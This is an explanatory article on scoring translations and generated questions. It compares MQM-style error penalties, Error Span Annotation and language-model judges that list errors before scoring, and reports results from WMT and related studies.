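The professionals who marked errors used Multidimensional Quality Metrics. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* describes it as a shared hierarchy of error types that users can adapt to their needs. Freitag and colleagues grouped the error types mainly under accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. On their severity scale, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader, and a minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. Raters can also record a personal preference as neutral, which doesn't affect the score.

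The penalty for a segment is then

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

The second term leaves out punctuation. A punctuation error that changes the meaning is major and carries the full 5-point penalty. If a translation is too garbled for the rater to separate its errors, the rater applies a single "non-translation" label, which carries a 25-point penalty. Raters otherwise mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is the highest possible penalty. The final score is the average over the raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) still calls this the standard formula.

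Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not base the choice on a measurement of how much major errors bother readers. MQM's general guidelines recommend 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about where it began.

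A fixed formula doesn't remove differences between raters either. For Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient rater deducted an average of 3.50 points per segment and the harshest deducted 6.27, although each rater judged a similar amount of output from every system.

### Marking errors and then choosing the score

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper alternative of the same name that leaves out the error types. The rater marks each error as minor or major, then scores the translation from 0 to 100 on a slider. Labels on the slider describe a translation at 33 as keeping some of the meaning, one at 66 as keeping most of it, and one at 100 as perfect in meaning and grammar. The marked errors stay visible while the rater chooses a score.

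Kocmi and colleagues had two objections to computing the score with a formula. The MQM penalty grows with length, so a text with two major errors loses 10 points, and two copies of that text lose 20, although the quality is the same. A single mistake can also affect two places. In one of their examples, the wrong German verb also made the auxiliary verb wrong, and the rater marked both, so a formula would deduct points twice.

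They tested the scheme on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier, higher-quality MQM annotation. When the researchers ignored the ESA raters' own scores and applied the MQM formula to their marks, the ranking got worse. The raters' scores therefore contained information that their marks did not, perhaps because these raters were not trained MQM annotators.

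An attention check supports this. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. The ESA raters scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases but marked the damaged words in only 56%. A list of errors can therefore omit something that affected the score, even when the same person produced both within a minute.

### A worked example

Suppose the summary of the library notice contained more mistakes and read, "The library closes on 3 June , and will reopens in Setpember." The closing date in the notice is 3 May. The MQM penalties were meant for translations, but they work the same way here.

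| Error span | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 June" | Factual error | Major | 5 |
| "will reopens" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| "Setpember" | Spelling | Minor | 1 |
| "June ," | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 7.1 |

To turn a penalty into a score between 0 and 1, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, use

score = (25 − penalty) / 25

and give 0 to any text with a penalty of 25 or more. The summary scores (25 − 7.1)/25, or 0.716. xCOMET is a model trained both to find errors in translations and to score them. It has no discount for punctuation, so it would turn this list into a score of 0.68. It also gives this computed score a weight of only two ninths in its final score, and the rest comes from scores that the model predicts directly.

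The next table shows how mistakes in the diagnosis change the score.

| Diagnosis | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 7.1 | 0.716 |
| Wrong date missed | 2.1 | 0.916 |
| Wrong date marked as minor | 3.1 | 0.876 |
| Grammar and spelling errors missed | 5.1 | 0.796 |
| A second major error invented | 12.1 | 0.516 |

Missing the date error raises the score by 0.2, and inventing a second major error lowers it by the same amount. Marking the date error as minor raises it by four fifths as much as missing it. Judging the severity of a major error correctly is therefore almost as important as finding it, while missing a minor error makes little difference.

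Evidence on overrating is harder to interpret when a detector often reports errors that aren't there. These false reports lower scores generally, so they can bring a lenient judge's average closer to people's even if the detector finds no more of the real errors. Studies of diagnosis therefore also need to check that good texts keep their high scores.

### A model lists the errors and a formula scores them

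Developers have put diagnosis into automatic grading in several ways. The simplest copies MQM and would grade the library summary as follows.

1. The prompt contains the notice, the summary and definitions of major and minor errors, often with examples of marked texts.
2. The model writes the list of four errors, with the span, type and severity of each.
3. A program reads the list, adds up the penalties and converts the total of 7.1 into 0.716.

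GEMBA-MQM works this way, and so does AutoMQM, which *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The model still judges what counts as an error, whether to treat a faulty passage as one error or two, and how severe each error is, but it has no influence on the score after that.

This makes the score easy to audit. A reader can check every deduction against the text, or recompute the score with different penalties. A wrong diagnosis changes the score by exactly the penalty for that error (unless the total has reached the cap), and no later step can correct it. Developers also have to handle badly formatted lists separately, because a program that can't read a list may find no errors in it and give the text full marks.

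### A model lists the errors and then chooses a score

A judge can instead follow the procedure of ESA:

1. The prompt asks for the errors first and a score afterwards.
2. The model writes the same list of four errors.
3. It then chooses a score with the notice, the summary and its own list in view, for instance 50 out of 100.

EAPrompt is one such method. The model analyzes the errors before giving a score, so it also judges how much they matter together. It could decide that a wrong closing date ruins a notice about a closure, whereas the formula takes off 5 points for any major error. It could also list the wrong date as major and still give the summary 95.

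A reader can check the list of errors but not how the judge turned it into a score. A partial check is to apply the MQM formula to the same list and examine the texts where its score is far from the judge's.

The effect of a wrong diagnosis is hard to predict. The model's score depends partly on the errors it has listed, so an invented error may lower the score by a little or a lot. A missed error may still lower the score, just as the ESA raters marked down damaged translations without highlighting the damage.

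### A separate detector informs the judge

The diagnosis can also come from a different model:

1. A detector reads the notice and the summary and reports a factual error, a grammar error, a spelling error and a punctuation error.
2. A program selects the errors that bear on the criterion. For accuracy, that is only the factual error.
3. The judge receives the notice, the summary, the criterion and the selected diagnosis, and chooses a score.

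Fu and colleagues' system, ErrEval, follows this plan with a detector that reports only error types. The detector would report that the summary contains a factual error, and the judge would have to locate the error and rate its severity. Both steps involve judgement, and the judge can overrule the detector.

Researchers can test the detector separately by comparing its output with errors people have labelled. They can also run the same judge with and without the diagnosis to isolate what the diagnosis contributes. Neither test shows why the judge gave a particular text a particular score.

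A wrong diagnosis affects the score only if the judge accepts it. A judge that checks the text might reject an invented error or find one that the detector missed. But a judge that accepts every diagnosis will mark down good texts for errors they don't contain, and a report of no errors could lead it to give a higher score than it would have without a diagnosis. The selection step can also leave out relevant errors, because if the developers have not linked an error type to a criterion, the judge won't receive that error when it scores that criterion.

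### The case for diagnosis

Fernandes and colleagues give two main reasons for asking for errors instead of a score. A rater who gives only a number may rush, and a user who sees only a low number can't tell which part of the text caused it or whether the judge made a mistake. When a formula computes the score from a list of errors, every deduction corresponds to a named error. A user who cares more about accuracy than style can also change the penalties without having anyone reread the texts.

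It is less certain that having to list errors makes a judge search the text properly. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of people who marked errors in the same English-to-Russian translations.

| Raters | Scheme | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
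| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | RATE, a more detailed scheme | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professional in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators did with the same scheme. A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, but the in-house evaluators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, while WMT's annotators found only 21% of theirs. Telling raters to mark every error evidently doesn't determine how thoroughly they search, and the same may be true of models.

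### What has to be true for the score to be right

Even a careful list of errors gives a good score only if the taxonomy covers the faults that matter, the detection is accurate, and the penalties match how much each fault matters to people. Quality must also depend mostly on the absence of errors.

**Coverage.** Popov and colleagues complain that MQM's core version has 36 subcategories but none for tautology, a common fault in Russian, and that some of its categories overlap. Developers can add error types. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) reports that the WMT 2024 scheme for English to Spanish included "Lacks creativity" and "Unnatural flow". Gaps do the most harm when a formula computes the score, because a fault with no category may not lower it. A rater or judge who chooses the score can still take the fault into account.

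People themselves are not very consistent at detecting errors. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to mark the same translations again two months later, the annotators marked overlapping errors only 29.3% of the time. In only 8.4% of cases did they also choose the same severity and exact error type. Almaghout and colleagues compared different people's annotations of WMT 2023 translations and found an F1 of only 0.51, even though they counted two marks as a match if they shared at least one character. This inconsistency matters most for the scores of single texts.

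**Penalties.** In ESA, each rater both marks errors and gives a score, so researchers can check the penalties against the scores. Kocmi and colleagues found that the weights that best reproduced the raters' scores counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This is good support for the usual ratio of 5 to 1. However, they measured the fit by correlation, which depends only on the ratio and can't show how many points out of 100 to deduct for a major error.

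The penalty for critical errors varies more. xCOMET takes off 10 points for one, so a text whose only error is critical scores 0.6. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) gives 25 points as the general penalty for critical errors such as non-translation. On the same scale, that text would score 0.

The scoring method can also change which translation wins. In a study by Popov and colleagues, professional translators marked errors and scored each segment out of 100 for accuracy and for fluency. The human translation had the highest average of those two scores among eight translations, but it led a system called Dubformer by only 0.07 points. When the researchers applied the MQM formula to the errors the same translators had marked, the human translation came third, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5.

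The formula's treatment of fluency probably explains much of this. The human translation was the most fluent of the eight but third in accuracy. On RATE's five-level severity scale, errors of meaning averaged 3.89, while other errors, such as those of grammar and style, averaged 2.74. The researchers counted levels 4 and 5 as major and levels 2 and 3 as minor, so the formula often deducted five points for an error of meaning but one for an error of language.

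### A text that is correct but dull

Another summary of the library notice might read: "The library will be closed from 3 May. The closure of the library is for repairs. The library will be open again in September." The facts and grammar are right, but the writing is clumsy and repetitive. If the list of errors is empty, the formula gives this summary 1.0, the same score as a well-written version.

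The ESA tutorial, for example, shows raters a German translation that is correct but not very natural, and tells them to mark no errors and score it at around 70%. A judge that chooses its own score after listing the errors could also list none and still score the text below 100%. A judge that gets its error list from a separate detector could do this too, though a report of no errors might make it less likely to lower the score.

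A taxonomy with a category for awkward style only partly solves the problem. One minor style error would lower the dull summary's score to 0.96, and a score of 0.70 would require a penalty of 7.5 points. Freitag and colleagues allow a rater to mark at most five errors in a segment, so a text with only minor errors cannot score below 0.80.

This may not matter for a notice about a library closure, since most readers only need the dates, but it matters more for fiction. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare human and machine translations of 15 recent novels, in passages of about 300 words. The readers highlighted both good and poor wording, then chose the version they preferred. They chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons.

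The researchers scored each version by subtracting the number of words marked as poor from the number marked as good. Readers preferred the higher-scoring version in 91.5% of the comparisons without a tie. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the readers highlighted the wording just before they chose. The human translations also had fewer words marked as poor than the machine translations (43 per thousand, compared with 101), so counting faults alone would often have favoured them too.

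Still, the readers marked 108 words per thousand as good in the human translations and 69 in the machine translations. In their comments on whole excerpts, they praised the human version as engaging or immersive in 12 of 30 cases and the machine version in 5. A score that starts at full marks and only deducts points for errors gives no credit for such qualities.

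## Does listing errors first improve the scoring of translations?

Listing errors first usually helps a language model rank translation systems, but it helps less, and less reliably, when the model compares individual translations. Weak models gain the most, while stronger ones gain a few percentage points or occasionally get worse. Translation has the longest record of direct comparisons, where researchers ran the same model on the same texts with and without a list of errors. Most of these comparisons date from 2023, so the models are old. They also tested only whether the scores ranked translations correctly or correlated with human scores, so they can't show whether listing errors makes a lenient judge stricter.

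### Four prompts from 2023

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, introduced GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model only for a score. The prompt contains the source sentence, the translation and, in one version, a human reference translation, but no examples. The model rates the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). A translation system's score is the average over all its translations.

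EAPrompt, from Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, splits the work into two prompts. An early version let the model choose the score after analysing the errors, but the version in the large comparison works differently:

1. The model sees one worked example in the same language pair, then lists the major and minor errors in the new translation.
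2. A second prompt asks for two numbers only, the count of major errors and the count of minor ones.
3. A program multiplies the major errors by a weight (6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 for the other two models) and adds the minor errors to get the penalty.

AutoMQM, a method by Fernandes and colleagues, uses one prompt to get a list of errors from the model, then calculates the score from that list with the MQM formula. Without examples, the models' lists were uninformative or hard for a program to read, so the prompt includes several translations that professionals had annotated.

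Finding annotated examples for every language pair is difficult, so *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) uses a prompt with three fixed examples that works for any pair. The prompt adds a critical severity level, and a formula again gives the score.

All four methods were evaluated on the same WMT 2022 test set, which has about 106,000 translated segments from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. The human scores are MQM scores from professional translators. Fernandes and colleagues left out Russian when they tested AutoMQM because they had no annotated examples for it.

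### Ranking translation systems

At system level, the studies report the share of system pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the human scores. The table compares each model's direct GEMBA-style scores with its scores after it diagnoses errors. The PaLM-2 figures cover two language pairs, and the others cover three.

| Model and method | No reference: direct | No reference: diagnosis | With reference: direct | With reference: diagnosis |
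|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, EAPrompt | 72.6% | 85.8% | 74.1% | 85.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, EAPrompt | 74.1% | 82.5% | 69.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, EAPrompt | 86.9% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GEMBA-MQM | 86.9% | 86.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4, GEMBA-MQM | 87.6% | 89.4% | – | – |
| PaLM-2 Bison, AutoMQM | 84.0% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| PaLM-2 Unicorn, AutoMQM | 80.5% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 87.6% |

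Diagnosis did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but several of the differences are small. Fernandes and colleagues count 13 to 15 systems per language pair, or 274 pairs of systems across the three language pairs. With GEMBA-MQM, GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore ranked only one fewer pair of systems correctly, and GPT-4 ranked five more. The large gains came from Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose direct scores ranked the systems poorly. With diagnosis, they roughly matched the best specialised metric of the time, MetricX-XXL, which reached 85.0%.

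The result also depends on how the direct prompt is worded. Kocmi and Federmann tried asking for one to five stars, or for one of five verbal quality classes, instead of a number up to 100. Without a reference, GPT-4 ranked 91.2% of pairs correctly with the verbal classes, compared with 89.4% with GEMBA-MQM. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 89.4% with stars and a reference, which would cut EAPrompt's advantage from 4.7 points to 1.8.

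Picking the best direct prompt after seeing the results favors direct scoring, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 62.0% with the verbal classes and no reference. But the EAPrompt results benefit from the same kind of selection, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of four prompt variants and the best weight for major errors on the data they used for the comparison. The choice of weight probably mattered little, because accuracy hardly changed once a major error counted at least five times as much as a minor one.

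GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 also ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly in the WMT 2023 evaluation, on data that its developers had not seen. This was the highest figure of any metric. The published results don't include a score that GPT-4 gave directly, without listing errors first, so they don't show how much of this success came from listing errors.

### Comparing single translations

For single translations, most of these studies use a different kind of pairwise accuracy. It is the share of all pairs of translations of the same sentence for which the judge agrees with people about which one is better, or that the two are equally good. Score differences below a calibrated threshold count as ties. Random answers would be right 33% of the time.

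Without references, the results were as follows.

| Model and method | English–German: direct | English–German: diagnosis | Chinese–English: direct | Chinese–English: diagnosis | English–Russian: direct | English–Russian: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, EAPrompt | 54.1% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, EAPrompt | 54.8% | 54.1% | 46.2% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 49.9% |
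| GPT-3.5 Turbo, EAPrompt | 54.7% | 55.7% | 47.6% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| PaLM-2 Bison, AutoMQM | 57.0% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 48.0% | – | – |
| PaLM-2 Unicorn, AutoMQM | 56.1% | 56.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% | – | – |

Diagnosing errors first did worse in three of the 13 comparisons, and where it helped, the gains were between 0.3 and 4.3 points. Adding a reference translation made little difference for EAPrompt, whose only loss was again with Mixtral on English to German. With a reference, Bison's loss on English to German became a gain of 2.4 points, but it still lost 0.9 points on Chinese to English.

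There is very little evidence on GPT-4, the strongest model of the period. Lu and colleagues ran it on only 600 Chinese-to-English samples, where Kendall's tau rose from 0.449 with direct scoring to 0.460 with EAPrompt, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The GEMBA-MQM study reports no segment-level comparison with direct scoring.

The advantage of diagnosis is much larger when measured by Pearson's correlation. For Chinese to English with a reference, Llama 2's direct scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human scores, compared with 0.39 for its EAPrompt scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.42. Part of this improvement may come from the shape of the scores. Human MQM scores lie mostly near zero, with a few large penalties, and a judge that adds up penalties produces the same pattern, unlike one that answers 95 most of the time.

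MetricX-XXL, trained on human ratings, compared single translations more accurately than any of the prompted models, reaching 54.4% to 60.6%. Training also worked better than diagnosis for Bison. When Fernandes and colleagues trained it to predict human scores without listing errors, its accuracy without references rose to 59.9% for English to German and 53.4% for Chinese to English, well above its results with AutoMQM. Bison could evidently give much better direct scores than it gave when prompted, so poor direct scores from a prompted model don't prove that it needs to list errors.

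### Model size, examples and counting

Fernandes and colleagues found that AutoMQM helped the larger PaLM-2 model, Unicorn, on every measure they reported, but had mixed results for the smaller model, Bison. They conclude that detailed diagnosis needs a large model. Yet in the EAPrompt study, the models with the worst direct scores gained the most. These findings are compatible because the gain depends on both how good the model's list of errors is and how bad its direct scores were. Without references, Bison's direct scores were slightly better than Unicorn's, so Bison had less to gain.

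Fernandes and colleagues tested how examples in the prompt affect scoring, trying 100 sets for each number of examples. AutoMQM's correlation with human scores rose as they added examples, up to four, and then levelled off. Examples almost never helped direct scoring, because the model copied the scores in them. Bison never gave a score of 79 without examples, but when the prompt included one translation scored 79, it gave 79 more often than any other score.

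The published AutoMQM results come from the sets of examples that performed best, whereas the direct prompt had no examples to choose among. Most sets came within 0.05 of the best correlation. An ordinary set could therefore eliminate Unicorn's gain of 0.03 on English to German with a reference, but probably not its gains of 0.09 to 0.18 in the other three comparisons.

How a list of errors is turned into a score can matter more than the list itself. Lu and colleagues first asked for the list and the two counts in a single prompt. Given a reference translation, Llama 2 then ranked only 56.9% of system pairs correctly and Mixtral 60.2%, much worse than with direct scoring. Asking for the counts in a second prompt raised these figures to 85.4% and 84.0%. When a program counted the listed errors instead, the figures were 85.0% and 82.8%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models miscounted when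 they had to list and count errors at once.

The choice of error types also affected how many errors the model reported. An earlier version of GEMBA-MQM had a category for local conventions, such as date and currency formats. On Microsoft's internal test data, GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of all the errors it reported in this category. One of them was the word "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission fee of 16.50 euros. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors reappeared under other types and the rest disappeared.

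The cleaner list did not reliably improve the scores. On the WMT 2022 data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at ranking systems fell from 89.8% to 86.5%. On the internal data, it rose by 1.7 points for Czech and German but fell by 0.2 points across all 15 languages. A judge can therefore rank systems well with a bad list of errors, as long as worse systems also get more of the false reports, so good rankings are weak evidence that the list is accurate.

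### Why a sound diagnosis can look poor on single translations

To do well at segment level, a judge has to separate translations of similar quality, but both kinds of scoring produce many ties. When GPT-4 scored the WMT 2022 translations directly, without a reference translation, it gave 61% of them a 95. It could still rank the systems because their average scores differed.

Another reason error lists cause ties is that no score falls between 0, for a translation with no listed errors, and −1, for one with a single minor error. Human MQM scores can fall between these values because they are often averages over two or three raters. In the following invented example, three raters have marked errors in five translations of one sentence, and only one rater saw a minor error in translation 3.

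| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty from the judge's error list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Direct score out of 100 | 93 | 96 | 95 | 90 | 60 |

The error list agrees with most of the raters on every translation. The direct scores wrongly put translation 3 above translation 1. Even so, the common measures disagree about which is better:

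| Measure | Error list | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, with the judge's ties counted as mistakes | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Pairwise accuracy, with credit for correct ties | 80% | 80% |

WMT used the first measure in 2020 and 2021 and switched to tau-b in 2022. The first measure ignores pairs that people tied and counts a tie by the judge as a mistake if people saw any difference. This favors the direct score, which never ties a pair and gets some of the close ones right by luck. Fernandes and colleagues chose pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties because versions of Kendall's tau treat ties inconsistently and some are biased against metrics that produce ties.

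Penalties are also coarse, so mislabeling one minor error as major can put a translation below most of the others. Such mistakes matter less when comparing whole systems, because each system translates roughly 2,000 segments.

Calibrating ties also causes a problem when most translations have no errors. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, four models with very different abilities all scored exactly 68.0% for English to Spanish at segment level, whether they saw the source, a reference or both. So did BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping words. The most likely explanation is that people had rated 68% of the pairs as ties, and no calibration setting scored better than treating every pair as a tie. If so, a judge can score 68% without telling any translations apart, and the identical scores don't show that the judges were equally good.

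### Removing false reports

If many translations contain no errors, falsely reported errors make the scores much less accurate. A single false major error puts a perfect translation below one with four real minor errors. Most later work on these methods has therefore tried to stop models from reporting errors that don't exist or don't matter.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, have the model test each error it has listed:

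1. The model lists the errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. For each error, it writes a version of the translation with that error corrected.
3. It compares the corrected version with the original, in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever comes first.
4. If the correction is no better than the original, the program drops the error from the list.

When this was tried with eight open models on the WMT 2022 data, accuracy on single translations rose with every model, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on average across the language pairs. Accuracy at ranking systems rose by up to 5.8 points, though one model gained nothing. On 1,000 translations into four Indian languages, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 14.4 points. Dropping errors at random made the scores worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from shorter lists.

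The method takes much more computation, because the two added steps generate more than twice as much text as the original diagnosis. The check is also imperfect, since about a quarter of the corrections that Mixtral 8x22B accepted were not improvements according to a separate quality metric. Because the method can only remove errors from the diagnosis, it can't lower a translation's score. It may therefore help a judge that is too harsh, but not one that overlooks errors.

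The main results don't include direct scores, so they show only that filtered lists are better than unfiltered ones. Mixtral 8x7B allows a rough comparison with direct scores, because this study and the EAPrompt study both tested it with the same test set and measures. Without references, its direct scores ranked 74.1% of system pairs correctly, while GEMBA-MQM reached 85.8% both before and after filtering. For English to German, where EAPrompt had made Mixtral worse, the unfiltered GEMBA-MQM lists scored 55.2% on single translations, slightly above the 54.8% from direct scores. So EAPrompt's loss seems to come from the prompt as much as from the model.

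*RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) studied very good translations, where false reports of errors matter most. In one test, GPT-4o received 1,000 Chinese-to-English translations, each with a marked passage, and had to name the type and severity of any error in that passage. Kim had inserted errors into half of the translations, and the rest were correct. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-4o recognised none of the correct translations as error-free. This is a harsh test, since marking a passage suggests that something is wrong with it and the prompt had no severity level for "no error".

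Kim's alternative replaces the choice between minor and major with a score out of 100 for each passage, based on a detailed description of the scale. With this method, GPT-4o recognised about 12% of the correct translations, which is better but still poor. Kim also compared these scores with overall scores that people had given to professional human translations. The highest correlation among several combinations of model and averaging method, for one language pair, was 0.35 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 for GEMBA-MQM. Kim doesn't test whether the same models would do as well if they scored the whole translation directly.

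The newest of these repairs changes which errors the model looks for. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that describing more error types to a model made it find more errors but also report more false ones. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Chinese-to-English translations. Precision is the share of flagged words that people had also marked, and recall is the share of human-marked words that the model flagged.

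| Error types described in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed types | 18.2% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| Short list | 14.8% | 65.6% | 24.2% |
| Full list | 10.9% | 76.5% | 19.1% |
| Types chosen for each translation | 22.3% | 69.8% | 33.8% |

A more complete taxonomy can thus make the diagnosis worse. In the last row, small classifiers that the researchers had trained on annotated translations first set aside the translations that were probably correct. For the rest, the classifiers selected up to three broad categories and the number of specific error types to describe. The first step wrongly set aside only 36 of the 555 translations with errors, but it also set aside only 350 of the 1,109 without errors, so most of the correct translations still went on to diagnosis.

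Xu and colleagues measured only whether the model marked the right words and did not compute scores. The MQM-APE results show that better error lists may not lead to better scores. Of the eight models, Mixtral 8x22B ranked the most system pairs correctly (88.3%), although only about 10% of the words it marked matched the human marks. Tower-13B, a model trained for translation, had about twice that precision (21.4%) but ranked fewer pairs correctly (85.0%).

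### Reasoning models and the WMT 2025 evaluation

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* tested four of them, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two smaller models, with the GEMBA-MQM prompt on WMT 2024 data. In nearly half of the comparisons, a reasoning model did worse than the ordinary model it was based on. The reasoning models also wrote about as much reasoning for easy translations as for hard ones.

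The study doesn't report direct scores from the reasoning models, but it compares ways of turning their error lists into scores. When QwQ-32B assigned a score after listing the errors, its average agreement with people was 68.1%, compared with 68.3% when the score was calculated from fixed penalties. When a different model, Qwen-2.5, assigned the score after reading the list, the results closely followed the scores it gave on its own, so it is unclear whether the list contributed anything.

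Training the models made more difference. The researchers wrote nearly 12,000 short examples of reasoning, based on professionals' annotations, that list the errors first and then the penalties. Training on these examples raised QwQ-32B's average agreement from 68.3% to 72.2% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 61.1% to 69.8%. The trained models also wrote about 1/35 as much text.

The researchers attribute the gain mainly to scores that match the distribution of human scores more closely. Before training, the models often found errors in translations that people considered faultless. They count this as "overestimation", although deducting points from a faultless translation underrates it. They didn't train a model on human scores alone, which would have shown whether the error lists mattered. That comparison is important because Fernandes and colleagues got large gains from training on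 scores alone.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 48 metrics, including some that use language models, on 16 language pairs, with source texts chosen to be hard to translate. Metrics using strong language models were best at ranking translation systems. On single translations, much simpler metrics that compare the translation with a human reference led the three best groups. One of them, chrF, only counts matching sequences of characters.

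This result was surprising because trained metrics had led in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand it. The simple metrics had a reference translation for most language pairs, while many of the language-model metrics worked without one. The texts were also longer than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied, including Bhojpuri and Maasai. The overall ranking mixes metrics that list errors with metrics that don't, and they use different models, so it provides little evidence about the effect of diagnosis itself. But it does show that the gap between system level and segment level persisted into 2025.

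### Human scores that come from error lists

Nearly all the comparisons between diagnosis and direct scoring use human MQM scores as the standard. A judge that lists errors and applies the MQM formula calculates its scores the same way the human scores were calculated. Both sets of scores have the same gap between the penalties for minor and major errors, give all error-free translations the same score and leave out qualities that aren't errors. Direct scores might therefore agree less with MQM even if they reflected readers' opinions equally well.

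How well a judge appears to perform may depend on which human scores it is compared with. In Kim's test on professional human translations, people's MQM scores correlated only 0.16 with overall scores from other people. The translations were all good, so there was little variation to measure, but a judge that reproduced the MQM scores perfectly would have matched the overall scores poorly.

The other result comes from Microsoft's internal data, where the human ratings are overall scores. There, GPT-3.5 Turbo with GEMBA-MQM ranked 78.4% of system pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 79.9% for COMETKiwi, a metric trained on human overall scores. On the WMT 2022 data, with MQM as the standard, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than COMETKiwi, with 86.5% to 78.8%. The two datasets also differ in languages and systems, so the type of human score is only one possible explanation for the reversal. Direct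 scores for the internal data would have tested this explanation, but Kocmi and Federmann don't report them.

The WMT 2025 evaluation used ESA instead for 14 of its 16 language pairs. ESA raters also look for errors first, so their ratings may still favour judges that do the same, but their scores aren't calculated by a formula. Each translation has two such ratings, which also show how well raters agree. Running one current model on these translations twice, once asking only for a score and once asking it to list errors first, would be a fairer test than any of the 2023 comparisons.

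## What happened when error diagnosis was added to judges of generated questions?

In ErrEval, which Fu and colleagues released in January 2026, telling judges which errors a question contained brought their scores closer to people's, but the weakest judge still gave full marks to most of the poor questions. ErrEval tests the case for diagnosis more directly than the translation studies do, because its main human scores are ordinary ratings rather than totals calculated from lists of errors. Fu and colleagues also measured how often a judge overrated poor questions with and without a diagnosis.

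### Writing a question to fit an answer

A question generator receives a passage and an answer, and must write a question that the answer fits. In one example, the passage mentions a text bearing the name of Töregene Khatun, identified as Ögedei's wife. Given her name as the answer, a model generated a question about which Mongol ruler's name appeared on one of the first works the Mongols printed. Human raters gave the question full marks for fluency, clarity and conciseness, but the lowest score for consistency, because the passage doesn't describe her as a ruler.

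Judges in this task score each criterion separately. Besides fluency, clarity and conciseness, which concern the wording, there are four criteria for content:

- Relevance is whether the question asks for key information in the passage.
- Consistency is whether the question agrees with the passage.
- Answerability is whether the passage gives a definite answer.
- Answer consistency is whether the answer given to the generator really answers the question.

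### Ten faults and a label for none

ErrEval's taxonomy has 11 labels, ten for faults and one called "No Error". Fu and colleagues based it on MQM and on the faults they found in 300 generated questions, about 46% of which had at least one fault. They also decided which criteria each fault can affect.

| Fault | Meaning | Criteria it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | An essential part is missing | Fluency, clarity, answerability, answer consistency |
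| Not A Question | The text is a statement or lacks the form of a question | Clarity, answerability, answer consistency |
| Spell Error | Words are misspelled | Fluency |
| Grammar Error | Word order, tense or agreement is wrong | Fluency, clarity |
| Vague | The question is unclear, too broad or ambiguous | Clarity, answerability, answer consistency |
| Unnecessary Copy from Passage | The question repeats large parts of the passage | Conciseness |
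| Off Topic | The question has nothing to do with the passage | Relevance, consistency, answerability, answer consistency |
| Factual Error | The question contradicts the passage | Consistency, answerability, answer consistency |
| Information Not Mentioned | The passage lacks the information asked for | Consistency, answerability, answer consistency |
| Off Target Answer | The question doesn't fit the given answer | Answer consistency |

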